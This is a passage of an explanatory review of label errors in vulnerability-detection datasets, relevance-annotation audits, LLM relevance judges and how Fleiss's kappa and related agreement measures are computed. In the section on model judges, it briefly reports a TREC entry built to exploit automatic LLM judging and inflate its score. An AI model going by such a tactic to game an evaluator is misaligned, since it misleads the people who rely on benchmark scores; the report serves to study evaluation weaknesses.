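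Keywords are weak evidence. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) examined D2A, a dataset built by searching commits for security words and combining the results with warnings from a program that scans code for flaws. Many commits that mentioned "memory" had nothing to do with unsafe memory use, and only 29% of the sampled labels were correct.

Labels can be wrong even when the linked commit is right. With wrong commits and undecided cases excluded, 48 of 87 functions in BigVul, 23 of 70 in Devign and 34 of 99 in DiverseVul were not the source of the flaw. Labeling every function that a genuine security fix touches as vulnerable is therefore likely to mislabel about a third or more of them.

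### Why audits of the same dataset disagree

Four teams have published accuracy figures for these datasets from hand-checked samples. Besides the three already mentioned, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked Devign before building a dataset of their own, PrimeVul. The figures are the share of vulnerable labels that each team judged correct:

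| Audit | Functions checked per dataset | Devign | BigVul | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 70 | 80% | 54% | not checked |
| Risse and colleagues | 100 | 47% | 39% | 65% |
| Chen and colleagues | 50, but about 32 for BigVul | not checked | 25% | 60% |
| Ding and colleagues | 50 | 24% | not checked | not checked |

Later papers often repeat the 25% figure for BigVul, and Ding and colleagues print it next to their own results, but it comes from a single measurement. Chen and colleagues sampled a total of 50 functions from BigVul and two other datasets. The percentages they report for BigVul (25%, 15.6%, 9.4% and 50%) fit counts of 8, 5, 3 and 16, so the 25% figure seems to be based on 32 functions.

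With samples this small, chance could account for some of the spread in the BigVul results, but not for the spread in the Devign results. The 95% confidence intervals for the three BigVul results are about 43–65%, 30–49% and 13–42%, so neighbouring intervals overlap. The intervals for the three Devign results are about 69–88%, 38–57% and 14–37%, and none of them overlap.

All 70 BigVul functions that Croft and colleagues checked are also among the 100 that Risse and colleagues checked. Zhang and Chen compared the two audits on these functions and found that they agreed on 77.1%, for a kappa of 0.55. It follows from their figures that Croft's team accepted 38 of the 70 labels and Risse's team 26. The teams disagreed on 16 functions, and in 14 of those Croft's team had accepted the label and Risse's had rejected it. We'd expect slips to go both ways, so it looks much more like the two teams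 applied different standards to the same code.

The published rules do differ:

- Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed lines were functionally relevant to the reported vulnerability. They did not ask whether anyone could exploit the flaw, and they counted ambiguous cases as correct. One such ambiguity was whether the caller of a vulnerable function is itself vulnerable.
- Risse and colleagues accepted only the function that was the source. If a programmer could have fixed the flaw either in a function or in its caller, they counted only the function and not the caller.
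- Chen and colleagues also rejected callers, and they rejected any function that held just one part of a flaw spread over several functions. Ding and colleagues used the same rule, with three annotators and a majority vote.

Chen and colleagues' breakdown of the BigVul labels lets us estimate how much the rule for accepting a label matters. They found 25% of the labels correct. Another 15.6% were on functions that shared a flaw with other functions, and accepting those would raise the figure to 41%, close to the 39% from Risse's team. A further 9.4% were on functions that had changed to stay consistent with the repair, such as callers with a new input. Accepting those too gives 50%, near the 54% from Croft's team, though Croft's team would have rejected some of them as clean-up. The sample had only about 32 functions, so the match may be partly luck, but the same sample can plausibly yield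 all three published results.

For Devign, by contrast, the two teams differed mostly over which commits were security fixes. In the error breakdown that Croft and colleagues published, 5 of their 70 Devign functions (7%) came from commits that had not fixed a vulnerability, against 27 of 100 for Risse's team. That accounts for 20 of the 33 points between the two results. Another 10 points come from functions that a genuine fix changed but that had not caused the vulnerability, and the three undecided functions account for the rest. Devign's items have no CVE report, so annotators have little more than the commit and its message. An annotator who asks whether the code matches the message would probably accept a fix for an ordinary bug, while one who asks whether an attacker could have used the bug would probably reject it.

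Another reason for the gap, according to Risse and colleagues, is that Croft's team measured accuracy over all functions, including the safe ones, whose labels are more often right. This appears to be a misreading. Croft and colleagues state that they examined only functions labelled vulnerable, because no reliable source exists for checking the others.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if every team used the same rule, because a single function often doesn't contain enough information. One function in DiverseVul, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, divides by a number that it receives from its caller, and the program crashes if that number is zero. Whether that can happen depends on whether the callers check the number first, which can't be seen in the function's own code. Risse and colleagues found that none of the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable could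 be recognised as such from their own code alone, and the two researchers agreed on this in 98% of cases. An auditor who required the flaw to be recognisable from the function alone would therefore have accepted none of the 300 labels.

### The functions labelled safe

The four hand audits checked only positive labels, but most items in these datasets have negative ones. A function gets the non-vulnerable label when nobody has reported a flaw in it, so some functions with that label are vulnerable. Croft and colleagues describe how this happens in BigVul. A commit fixes one function in a file, the program labels the file's other functions safe, and years later someone reports a vulnerability in one of them. The same code then appears twice, once with each label. They found such contradictions in only about 0.1% of BigVul's items, but a contradiction appears only if someone later finds the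 flaw. An earlier study by the same group found at least twice as many hidden vulnerabilities as known ones in its data.

Contradictory labels are more common between datasets than within them. Zhang and Chen compared BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul after removing comments and differences in spacing. Of 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable, 2,707 (10.5%) also appeared with a non-vulnerable label, and 2,210 of those conflicts were between datasets. Merging the datasets to get more training data therefore gives the model contradictory examples.

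Reading the code of a function labeled safe is usually not enough to confirm the label. Risse and colleagues took 90 such functions, tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable, and succeeded for 82. This doesn't show that the 82 labels are wrong, because the invented programs aren't the real ones.

### Stricter links

When commits change several functions, a dataset builder can use only those that leave little doubt about which function was at fault. For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues pooled the commits of BigVul, DiverseVul and two similar datasets, and labelled a function vulnerable under either of two rules. The first rule requires the function to be the only one that a security commit changed. The second requires the vulnerability's official description to name the function, or to name its file when the commit changed nothing else in that file. When the team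 hand-checked samples, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. By the same strict standard, 24% of Devign's labels were correct.

PrimeVul's stricter rules reduce its coverage. It has 6,968 vulnerable functions from four datasets. DiverseVul alone has 18,945, of which about 11,000 are correctly labelled if its builders' estimate of 60% is right. The rules must therefore have discarded thousands of correctly labelled functions. They also favour simple repairs, so flaws that need changes in many places to fix are probably scarcer in PrimeVul than in real software.

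Models do far worse on PrimeVul than on BigVul. Researchers usually score detectors by *F1*, which is high only if a model finds most of the vulnerable functions and raises few false alarms. Ding and colleagues trained and tested StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, on each dataset, and it reached an F1 of 68% on BigVul and 18% on PrimeVul. Cleaner labels are only one reason for the drop. PrimeVul also has no copies of training functions in its test set, takes its test functions from later commits than its training functions, and has a smaller share of vulnerable functions, which makes a high F1 harder to reach.

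Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, keep more of the uncertain labels in their dataset, VulSpot, and grade every vulnerable label as high, medium or low confidence. A label is high if the commit changed only one function or the CVE description names the function, medium if the function was the only one changed in its file, and low if only the commit message names it. Of the 15,932 vulnerable C and C++ functions, 81% are graded high. Users can choose a balance between accuracy and dataset size, but Ouchebara and Dupont have not yet audited the grades by hand, so the error rate within each grade is unknown.

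A dataset can also link a vulnerability to the commit that introduced it, as *VICBench* (2026) does. Its validation suggests that this commit is also hard to identify. A person and an AI agent each searched for the introducing commits of 100 vulnerabilities, and they picked the same commit in 71 cases. A second person, who could see both answers and the reasoning behind them, settled the other 29.

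### Checking every positive label by running the code

None of the hand audits corrects wrong labels outside its sample. For *VulValidate*, published in October 2026, Zhang and Chen had AI agents test all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. The agents rebuilt the old programs and tried to make each function fail. The project cost about $60,000. Checking that many functions by hand, at the pace of Risse's two researchers, would take nearly 18,000 hours of human work.

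| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as vulnerable | 4,412 (40.5%) | 5,537 (92.2%) | 10,561 (55.7%) | 20,510 (57.2%) |
| Corrected to non-vulnerable | 4,730 (43.4%) | 87 (1.4%) | 2,002 (10.6%) | 6,819 (19.0%) |
| Tested but undecided | 1,480 (13.6%) | 374 (6.2%) | 6,127 (32.3%) | 7,981 (22.3%) |
| Could not be tested | 278 (2.6%) | 6 (0.1%) | 255 (1.3%) | 539 (1.5%) |

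The undecided group is large because a failed attack does not prove that a function is safe. The agents may have tried the wrong inputs. Zhang and Chen therefore corrected a label only when the attack reached the disputed code and there was also a reason in the source code to reject the label.

If the new audit's decided cases are right, each dataset's accuracy depends on how many of the undecided labels are correct. BigVul's accuracy would be between 40% if none are correct and 57% if all are. Risse's team reported 39% and Croft's reported 54%, which are near the two ends of that range. PrimeVul's accuracy would be at least 92%, which fits its builders' hand check. DiverseVul's could be anywhere from 56% to 89%, so the audit narrows it down less than its size might suggest.

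To check the agents, two authors reviewed 581 randomly chosen decisions without knowing what the agents had concluded. They jointly supported 545 of the decisions, contradicted 12, and found too little evidence for 24. Depending on the dataset, they supported 90–92% of confirmations and 93–99% of corrections. Because both reviewers had helped write the criteria, these results are better evidence that the agents followed the criteria than that the criteria are right.

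The comparison with earlier audits is a more independent test. On the BigVul functions that both had decided, the agents agreed with Risse's team with a kappa of 0.55, the same as between Risse's team and Croft's. The agents' kappa was 0.50 with Risse's team on DiverseVul and 0.36 with Croft's team on BigVul. The agents therefore agreed with the human experts on Risse's team about as well as Croft's team did, but noticeably less well with the experts on Croft's team.

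The results also depend on what counts as a correct label. In 17 of the agents' 21 BigVul disagreements with Risse's team, the agents had confirmed a function that the researchers called secure. For seven of these, the researchers had traced the reported flaw to another function in the same commit, and for ten they thought the commit was not a security fix. The agents' rule was to confirm any real defect they could trace to the function, even if it was not the one in the CVE report or an attacker could not reach it. "Confirmed" therefore means that the function has a demonstrable defect, and some of the 20,510 may not be vulnerabilities in the sense the original label implied.

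Zhang and Chen also rescored five existing detectors on the corrected test sets without retraining them. F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell for all five on both datasets, by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul. The corrected test sets also leave out the undecided functions and duplicates, so the drop may not come from the corrected labels alone.

CodeT5, a language model for code, had the largest drop, with its F1 on BigVul falling from 0.88 to 0.61. When Zhang and Chen removed the relabelled functions from the test instead of counting them as safe, its F1 recovered to 0.82. So most of the loss came from functions that CodeT5 flagged as vulnerable but the audit had relabelled as safe. The model had apparently learned to recognise the kind of code that security fixes change, which raised its score under the original labels.

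An experiment by Risse and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appears in a function, which discards the order of the code and most of its meaning. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, where the best published detector had 96%. On DiverseVul, where their audit had found fewer wrong labels, it reached 11%, against 48% for the best detector.

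## How are people asked to check relevance, and how much do they disagree?

The audits of vulnerability datasets gave different results largely because each team had its own rule for a correct label. Relevance is even harder to judge, because it depends on what the person searching wanted, and a crawled record rarely includes that. The result of a relevance audit therefore depends on the instructions, the sample and the checkers.

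### The written definition and the scale

Some definitions of relevance specify what annotators should look for. Wei and colleagues, whose benchmark pairs literature-search queries with papers, told their experts to count a paper as relevant if its full text held enough evidence to satisfy the query. An annotator can usually decide by checking whether the paper contains that evidence.

*ORBIT* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had to ask a vaguer question. It is a test for recommendation systems built from people's real browsing histories. To protect privacy, it replaces every page with the most similar one from a public collection of 87 million. Annotators rated from 1 to 5 whether the original and its replacement reflected the same user interest. A music theory textbook replaced by a later volume in its series averaged 5. A *Rolling Stone* page of culture articles replaced by an offer of magazine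 subscriptions averaged 3.8. A Reddit thread about a bike thief in Madison replaced by the city's bike-sharing site averaged 2.6. Careful people could defend a higher or lower score for the last two, since the original page does not show why the user visited it.

The relevance scale can have two or more levels. *KuaiSearch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses four to rate products returned by shopping searches on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. A product scores 3 if it fully satisfies the search, 2 if it is the right kind of product but misses an important condition such as the brand, 1 if it is only from a related category, and 0 if it is clearly irrelevant. A newborn's cotton hat returned for "cotton girl's hat" scores 2.

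A relevance scale with more levels records more information but gives annotators more to disagree about. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for test items that fit a use someone describes, such as "organic chemistry". Practitioners rated the results as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant, and most of their disagreements were over whether a result was relevant or partially relevant. An auditor who only needs to know whether an item belongs in the set can merge those two levels.

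The share of pairs counted as relevant depends heavily on how graded scores are merged into two classes. In the KuaiSearch data, 34% of the 46,422 pairs have a score of 3 and another 34% have a score of 2. Li and colleagues count only the 3s as positive when they test models. Counting the 2s as well would double the share of positives to about two thirds.

### Drawing the sample and hiding the source

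A random sample represents the whole dataset but may contain few doubtful cases. He and colleagues ranked their page replacements by the search's similarity score, divided the ranking into 100 buckets and took one replacement from each. This guaranteed that the sample included the weakest matches, and it showed that annotators' ratings generally rose with the score. Such a sample also gives a fair average for the whole dataset if every bucket holds the same number of items. If the buckets cover equal ranges of the score instead, the auditor has to weight each rating by the size of its bucket.

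Some samples are deliberately unrepresentative. For three of their five groups of use cases, Diddee and colleagues had people check the ten cases that a model judge had scored highest, to find out whether the high scores were deserved. This is a sensible way to test the judge, but the average from those cases is weak evidence of the tool's usual performance.

Annotators who know that a program has already matched two records may be inclined to accept the match. Auditors can guard against this by hiding where each candidate came from and by mixing in decoys. *ABCD-LINK* (Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) used decoys. Its annotators linked sentences in peer reviews to the sentences they discuss in the reviewed papers, and sentences in one news article to those reporting the same facts in another. For each review sentence, they saw up to eight candidates: three from a search program, three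 from the same program with a language model filtering its results, and two picked at random. They accepted 73% of the links that both methods suggested and 6% of the random ones, so they were not approving everything they saw.

Wei and colleagues hid where the queries came from when they asked which of two sounded more like a real search. But their relevance check included only pairs from their own pipeline. The experts accepted nearly all of them, and because the check had no mismatched pairs, we can't tell how often they would have accepted bad ones.

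Annotators also need enough context to judge. In *Stay on Topic, Please*, Alshehri, Stanojevic and colleagues (2021) asked three native English speakers how closely readers' comments matched the news articles they were posted under. The annotators saw each comment without its thread, so a reply appeared without the remark it answered. One article reported Donald Trump's call for surveillance of Muslims after the 2016 Brussels attack, and a comment on it said Europe had become "Eurabia". Two annotators called the comment irrelevant, and the third put it in the same broad category as the article. Alshehri and colleagues thought the third answer was the best, but choosing it took some knowledge of European politics at the time.

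### Training, numbers and adjudication

Builders can train annotators, test them, or both. Basch and colleagues recruited 15 people from Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and gave them a pair of documents in which the researchers had already marked 30 links. They kept the two people whose answers best matched the researchers', with a Cohen's kappa (the two-person version of the statistic) of 0.68 for peer reviews and 0.72 for news. The chosen annotators then labelled 20 pairs of documents in each domain and discussed problems with the researchers halfway through. Their agreement with each other over the full set was lower, at 0.59 and 0.60. Some drop was likely, because the two best scores out of 15 on a 30-link test were probably partly luck.

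When two annotators disagree about an item, a third person usually settles it. *DSEBench* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests dataset search in which a user supplies a query and an example dataset and wants others like it. Twenty-four computer science students judged 7,415 combinations on a scale from 0 to 2, two students to each. If the two differed, a third student judged the item and the majority score became the label. In fewer than 3% of cases all three gave different scores, and the label became 1, the average. The students also had to mark which parts of a dataset's description had persuaded them, and the annotation tool shuffled those parts so that the first one did not always get the most attention.

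Alshehri and colleagues averaged the three scores and rounded the result, which can discard the best judgment. The Eurabia comment received two votes for "irrelevant" (0) and one for "same category" (1). The average of 0.33 rounds to 0, so the final label is "irrelevant", which the researchers thought was the worse answer.

Li and colleagues did the most to resolve disagreements. Their three annotators each labelled every pair independently and wrote a justification for each label, producing more than 139,000 justifications. A vote settled ordinary disagreements. For serious ones, the annotators met, reread the guidelines and the case, and labelled it again on their own.

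When agreement is measured matters as much as how it is measured. Annotators who have discussed a case will mostly agree on it, so agreement measured afterwards is weak evidence that the task was clear. Li and colleagues measured agreement on the raw labels before any voting, and Wei and colleagues computed their kappas for the realism comparisons from the first two independent judgments.

### The published figures

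| Audit | What annotators judged | Annotators per item and scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Product against shopping query | 3, trained; 4 levels | 93%; Fleiss's kappa 0.89 |
| Basch and colleagues | Sentence against sentence in another document | 2, chosen by test; yes or no | Cohen's kappa 0.59 (reviews), 0.60 (news) |
| Shi and colleagues | Dataset against query, and against an example dataset | 2, plus a third if they differ; 3 levels | 69% and 68%; Krippendorff's alpha 0.51 and 0.52 |
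| He and colleagues | Web page against its replacement | 5; 5 levels | Cohen's kappa 0.37 |
| Alshehri and colleagues | Reader's comment against news article | 3; 4 levels | Fleiss's kappa 0.22 to 0.45; Krippendorff's alpha 0.42 to 0.66 |
| Diddee and colleagues | Test item against described use | 3; 3 levels | Fleiss's kappa 0.10 to 0.29 |
| Wei and colleagues | Paper against literature query | Experts; yes or no | None published; 96.7% judged relevant |

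The coefficients in the last column are not interchangeable. Fleiss's kappa counts all disagreements equally, whether "relevant" is paired with "partially relevant" or with "irrelevant". Krippendorff's alpha has the same scale, but it can count the first disagreement as smaller than the second. Alshehri and colleagues calculated both on the same labels for the news comments. For comments on the *Wall Street Journal*, kappa was 0.22 and alpha was 0.42.

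The DSEBench alphas therefore look better than they should beside the kappas in the table. Shi and colleagues published the share of items on which two students agreed and how often each score occurred, which is enough to calculate a rough kappa. It is about 0.35 for relevance to the query and 0.46 for similarity to the example. That would put DSEBench near the news comments and ORBIT, and well below ABCD-LINK.

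Verbal descriptions of agreement are also unreliable. On the conventional scale that Alshehri et al. quote, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and "moderate" starts at 0.41. But He et al. call 0.372 moderate, and Diddee et al. describe a range that ends at 0.29 as "slight to moderate".

### Why some audits agree so much more than others

KuaiSearch's kappa of 0.89 is far above the rest, probably for several reasons. Its annotators could compare the category, brand and material in the search with those in the product listing. They had also worked on shopping search and trained on written guidelines, and having to justify each label must have discouraged guessing. By contrast, ORBIT's annotators had to infer a stranger's interest from a web page, and BenchBrowser's raters had to decide whether a test question was good evidence of an ability described in a few words.

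We can't tell how much of the gap comes from training and how much from the task, because no team varied one while holding the other fixed. The ABCD-LINK results suggest that training has limits, since its two annotators had passed a test and received feedback but reached agreement of only about 0.6 on links that are often implicit.

There is better evidence that the material being judged affects agreement. When Wei and colleagues had annotators compare how realistic two queries sounded, the annotators came from the same group of five researchers and had the same instructions throughout. Their kappa was 0.78 when they compared the benchmark's queries with ones that a model had written unaided, which sounded plainly artificial. It was 0.24 against queries written by people and 0.16 against model queries that people had edited. Most comparisons in these last two sets ended in ties, and the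 annotators apparently had little basis for choosing.

Kappa also falls when nearly every item should get the same label, for reasons the next section explains. Diddee and colleagues' lowest value, 0.10, is for broad topics such as law or marketing, where the practitioners' average rating was 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. They thought almost everything was relevant, so the low kappa does not mean that the results were poor. The use cases with established benchmarks had a lower average rating, 0.58, and a higher kappa, 0.29.

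High agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are right. Three people who have learned the same guidelines may all apply a narrow rule that shoppers might not share. A shopper who wants any cotton hat for a small girl might be happy with the hat that scored 2.

### Auditing what the search missed

In most of the studies, annotators judged pairs that a program had proposed, so they could not find the relevant pairs that the program had missed. The exception was the news-comment study, where the pairs were a random selection of articles and comments. The most direct way to find missed pairs is to have annotators look at everything, which is practical only for a small part of the data.

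Basch and colleagues did this for about a tenth of their document pairs. They marked every link between the two documents in each pair, without relying on the programs' suggestions, and found 102 links in the peer-review data and 80 in the news data. They could then work out what share of these each program would have found:

| Method | Share of news links found | Share of peer-review links found |
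|---|---|---|
| Search program alone | 57% | 28% |
| Search program with language-model filter | 77% | 59% |
| Suggested by both | 54% | 26% |

If annotators had checked every suggestion from either method, they would have seen an estimated 80% of the links in news and 61% in peer reviews (the sum of the first two rows minus the third). A dataset built this way would therefore miss about a fifth of the news links and two fifths of the peer-review links, however carefully people checked the suggestions. The estimate is rough because a tenth of the data is only about two document pairs in each domain.

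The peer-review result also shows that a high acceptance rate doesn't mean a dataset is complete. Annotators accepted 78% of the review links that both methods suggested, the highest rate in the study, but those suggestions covered only about a quarter of the links that existed. A dataset built only from those suggestions would have few wrong labels but many missing ones.

A person can check two documents exhaustively by reading both, but this isn't practical for a large collection. Sampling unjudged pairs at random doesn't work there either. BRIGHT's biology collection, for example, has 5.9 million possible query-document pairs. If each of its 103 queries lacked five positives, only one pair in about 11,500 would be a missing positive, and a random sample of 1,000 pairs would probably contain none. Auditors of large collections therefore look where missing positives are likely, usually by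 pooling the top results of many search systems. They can also choose a few queries and search the collection for relevant documents using every available method.

### Does disagreement change which system wins?

If two annotators often disagree about relevance, a test that relies on one of them might favor systems that suit that person's taste. Ellen Voorhees of NIST, which runs TREC, examined this possibility in a 1998 paper, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*.

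TREC normally has one annotator judge all the documents for a search topic. For about fifty topics, Voorhees had two more annotators independently judge a sample of the same documents. Of the documents that at least one annotator in a pair called relevant, both called only 42% to 49% relevant, depending on the pair. Of those that at least one of the three called relevant, all three agreed on 30%.

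She then rescored the search systems many times, each time choosing a different mix of annotators for the topics. The scores changed considerably, but the order of the systems hardly did. She measured this with *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings place in the same order, minus the share they place in opposite orders. The average was 0.938, so only about 3% of the pairs swapped places. In a harder test, she compared NIST's labels for a later TREC with labels that a University of Waterloo team had made separately. Tau was 0.896, so about 5% of the pairs swapped.

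The system rankings are stable because the annotators' differences have little to do with which system found a document. When one annotator is stricter than another or reads a topic differently, the scores of all systems rise or fall together. The remaining differences mostly average out over fifty topics, each of which usually has many relevant documents.

This is good news for any benchmark with moderate kappas, including several in the table, but it has limits. In the first experiment, the additional annotators judged only documents that the original annotator had also judged, so it couldn't reveal the effect of relevant documents that nobody had read. Many crawled benchmarks also have only one positive per query, so a single disputed label can decide the whole score for that query. Most importantly, the label errors have to be unrelated to the systems being compared. A label that came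 from a particular search program or AI model may favour systems that resemble that program or model.

### Can a model judge do the annotators' work?

That last condition has been at the centre of a dispute since late 2024. Human labels are expensive. Shi and colleagues had people judge only their 7,415 test items and gave the 337,976 training items to GLM-3-Turbo, a language model. If models could judge test items as well as people do, builders could label every pair instead of a sample, and most missing positives would disappear.

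*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared NIST's manual labels with those of UMBRELA, an automatic judge, on 77 sets of results from 19 teams at TREC. Both sets of labels produced very similar rankings of the systems, and the paper concluded that the automatic labels could replace the manual ones for ranking systems. When people labeled with the model's help, the rankings were no closer to the fully manual ones than those from the automatic labels. The human annotators were stricter than the model, but this doesn't affect the ranking if it applies equally to every system.

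Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz replied within weeks, in *LLM-Based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They questioned whether agreement on existing systems shows that the labels will work for future ones, which benchmarks are meant to evaluate. They also described an entry to the same TREC evaluation that was designed to exploit automatic judging and showed how easily a system can earn an inflated score. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Ian Soboroff of NIST made the related argument that if a model's labels are the answer key, a search system better than the model will lose points wherever the two differ, so the benchmark can't measure progress beyond the model.

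Shi and colleagues found that GLM-3-Turbo's labels were only 73% accurate for relevance and 69% for similarity. They raised accuracy to over 85% by deleting labels that conflicted with the amount of shared wording, such as a "relevant" label on a dataset that contained almost none of the query's words. Only 122,585 of the 337,976 items had a complete set of labels afterwards. The remaining items are probably easier than the original set, because the filter removes cases in which wording and meaning diverge, along with some correct labels. Shi and colleagues accept this drawback for training data, but used human labels for the test data.

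Diddee and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's ratings with those of their practitioners, three of whom had rated every item. These are the average ratings, where 1 is relevant, 0.5 partially relevant and 0 irrelevant:

| Use cases | Human average | Model average | Rank correlation between human and model | Fleiss's kappa among the humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, such as winter gardening tips | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
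| Those with an established benchmark | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| New ones suggested by practitioners | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Skills, such as creative writing | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Topics, such as law | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The model's and people's average scores are close in three of the five groups. For skills, the model's average was 0.11 higher, but some of that gap is expected because the researchers picked the skills with the highest model scores. This selection can't explain the 0.30 gap for use cases with an established benchmark, because people checked all of those. Diddee and colleagues traced that gap to a few short descriptions that were too broad for the specialised benchmarks they represented.

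In the last two columns, the model matched people's ratings best in the groups where people agreed best with one another. We'd expect this if much of the mismatch came from hard questions rather than from the model, although five groups are too few to be sure. A model's agreement with people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. Thakur and colleagues' kappa of 0.39 between GPT-4o and human annotators is about the same as ORBIT's five people achieved among themselves, though it sounds poor on its own. A fair test compares the model with each person and the people with one another, on the same items.

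Agreement between two models is weaker evidence. When Diddee and colleagues repeated their evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, its results correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.795, well above either model's likely correlation with people. Two models may make the same mistakes, and a search system built on a similar model may make them too. Voorhees's result doesn't apply to shared errors, because they don't average out.

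Models are more reliable when they propose labels and people decide. Basch and colleagues' annotators accepted 57% of the links that only the model-filtered search had suggested, against 30% of those that only the plain search had suggested. Ban and colleagues' method requires less human labelling because people see only the cases that the models can't resolve. But a builder who uses it still needs a set of independent human labels to find errors in the cases that the models did resolve.

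## What does Fleiss's kappa measure, and what does its value say about a dataset?

Fleiss's kappa measures how far a group of annotators' agreement exceeds the level expected by chance. Annotators who labelled at random would still agree some of the time, and they would agree very often if they gave almost every item the same label. The statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced the measure in 1971 for studies in which several people sort the same items into categories. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when agreement is below chance.

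Kappa measures agreement among the annotators, not the accuracy of the labels that a program gave the dataset. Suppose three annotators check 100 question-and-page pairs that a program labelled relevant, and all three reject the same 60 pairs and accept the other 40. Kappa is 1, but by their judgment 60% of the program's labels are wrong. Conversely, a dataset with hardly any errors can have a kappa of about 0.

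### Working out kappa for ten items

Three annotators mark ten pairs as "relevant" or "not relevant":

| Number of items | Votes for "relevant" | Votes for "not relevant" | Agreement on each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |

An item's agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who gave it the same label. Three annotators form three pairs, so the item's agreement is 1 if all three chose the same label and 1/3 if only two did. For *n* annotators, of whom *n*ⱼ chose label *j*, the item's agreement is the sum of *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) over all labels, divided by *n*(*n* − 1).

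Observed agreement is the average of the item scores. Seven items score 1 and three score 1/3, which gives (7 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.80.

Fleiss's kappa estimates chance agreement by pooling all 30 labels, regardless of who gave them. Of these, 23 are "relevant" (76.7%) and 7 are "not relevant" (23.3%). Two labels drawn at random with those frequencies would match with probability 0.767² + 0.233², or about 0.642.

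Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(0.80 − 0.642) ÷ (1 − 0.642) = 0.158 ÷ 0.358 = 0.44

If four items were unanimously relevant and three unanimously not, with the same three splits, observed agreement would still be 0.80. But the pool would have 17 "relevant" labels and 13 others, so chance agreement would drop to 0.509 and kappa would rise to 0.291 ÷ 0.491, or 0.59.

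The reason is that kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Observed disagreement is 0.20 in both cases, but expected disagreement is 0.358 in the first and 0.491 in the second. With two labels, expected disagreement is twice the product of their shares. It peaks at 0.5 when the labels are equally common and shrinks towards zero as one label's share approaches 1. Each disagreement therefore lowers kappa more when one label is much more common than the other.

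Kappa also depends on the number of labels. Suppose two annotators are each right 85% of the time, their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, and the true labels are equally common. Their kappa is then 0.49 with two labels, 0.60 with three and 0.69 with ten, because chance agreement falls as the number of labels grows. A kappa from a yes-or-no audit is therefore not comparable with one from a ten-way classification.

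### Which coefficient fits which audit

*Cohen's kappa*, from 1960, is for two annotators who both label every item. It uses the same ratio as Fleiss's kappa but calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies. *Scott's pi*, from 1955, is also for two annotators but calculates chance agreement from their pooled labels. Despite its name, Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi to larger groups. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, makes the common mistake of calling Fleiss's kappa a generalisation of Cohen's kappa.

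Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi differ when one annotator is stricter than the other. Suppose a lenient annotator accepts 70 of 100 pairs and a strict one accepts 40, all of which the lenient one also accepted. They agree on 70 pairs, so Cohen's kappa is 0.44 and Scott's pi is 0.39. If each annotator had accepted 55 pairs and they still agreed on 70, both coefficients would be 0.39. Cohen's kappa is higher for the annotators with different standards because the agreement it expects by chance is lower.

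That suits a study of two particular people. In most audits, though, the annotators are interchangeable members of a team or crowd, and the auditor wants to detect differences in strictness, among other things. Fleiss's kappa fits those audits better. It allows different people to label different items, as long as every item has the same number of labels.

*Krippendorff's alpha* can be calculated even when some labels are missing. It uses every item with at least two labels, weighted by the number of labels. It also makes a small correction by never pairing a label with itself when estimating chance agreement. For the ten items above, alpha is 0.46 and kappa is 0.44. If one annotator skipped one of the six unanimously relevant items, Fleiss's formula would no longer apply, but alpha would be 0.45. With complete yes-or-no labels on a few hundred items, alpha and kappa are nearly identical.

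For ordered grades, such as irrelevant, partly relevant and relevant, alpha and *weighted* versions of Cohen's kappa can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement. Linear weights make the penalty proportional to the distance between the grades, and quadratic weights to its square. Suppose two annotators grade 100 pairs on that three-level scale. They agree on 70, differ by one grade on 30 and never differ by two:

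| | Both chose this grade | Total for each annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 20 | 25 |
| Partly relevant | 20 | 35 |
| Relevant | 30 | 40 |

Kappa is 0.54 without weights, 0.65 with linear weights and 0.76 with quadratic weights. Quadratic weights are reasonable if confusing "partly relevant" with "relevant" does little harm. If the benchmark will count only the top grade as positive, that confusion changes the answer key, so the auditor should merge the lower grades before calculating kappa on the two remaining classes, which gives 0.58 here.

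### When nearly every item deserves the same label

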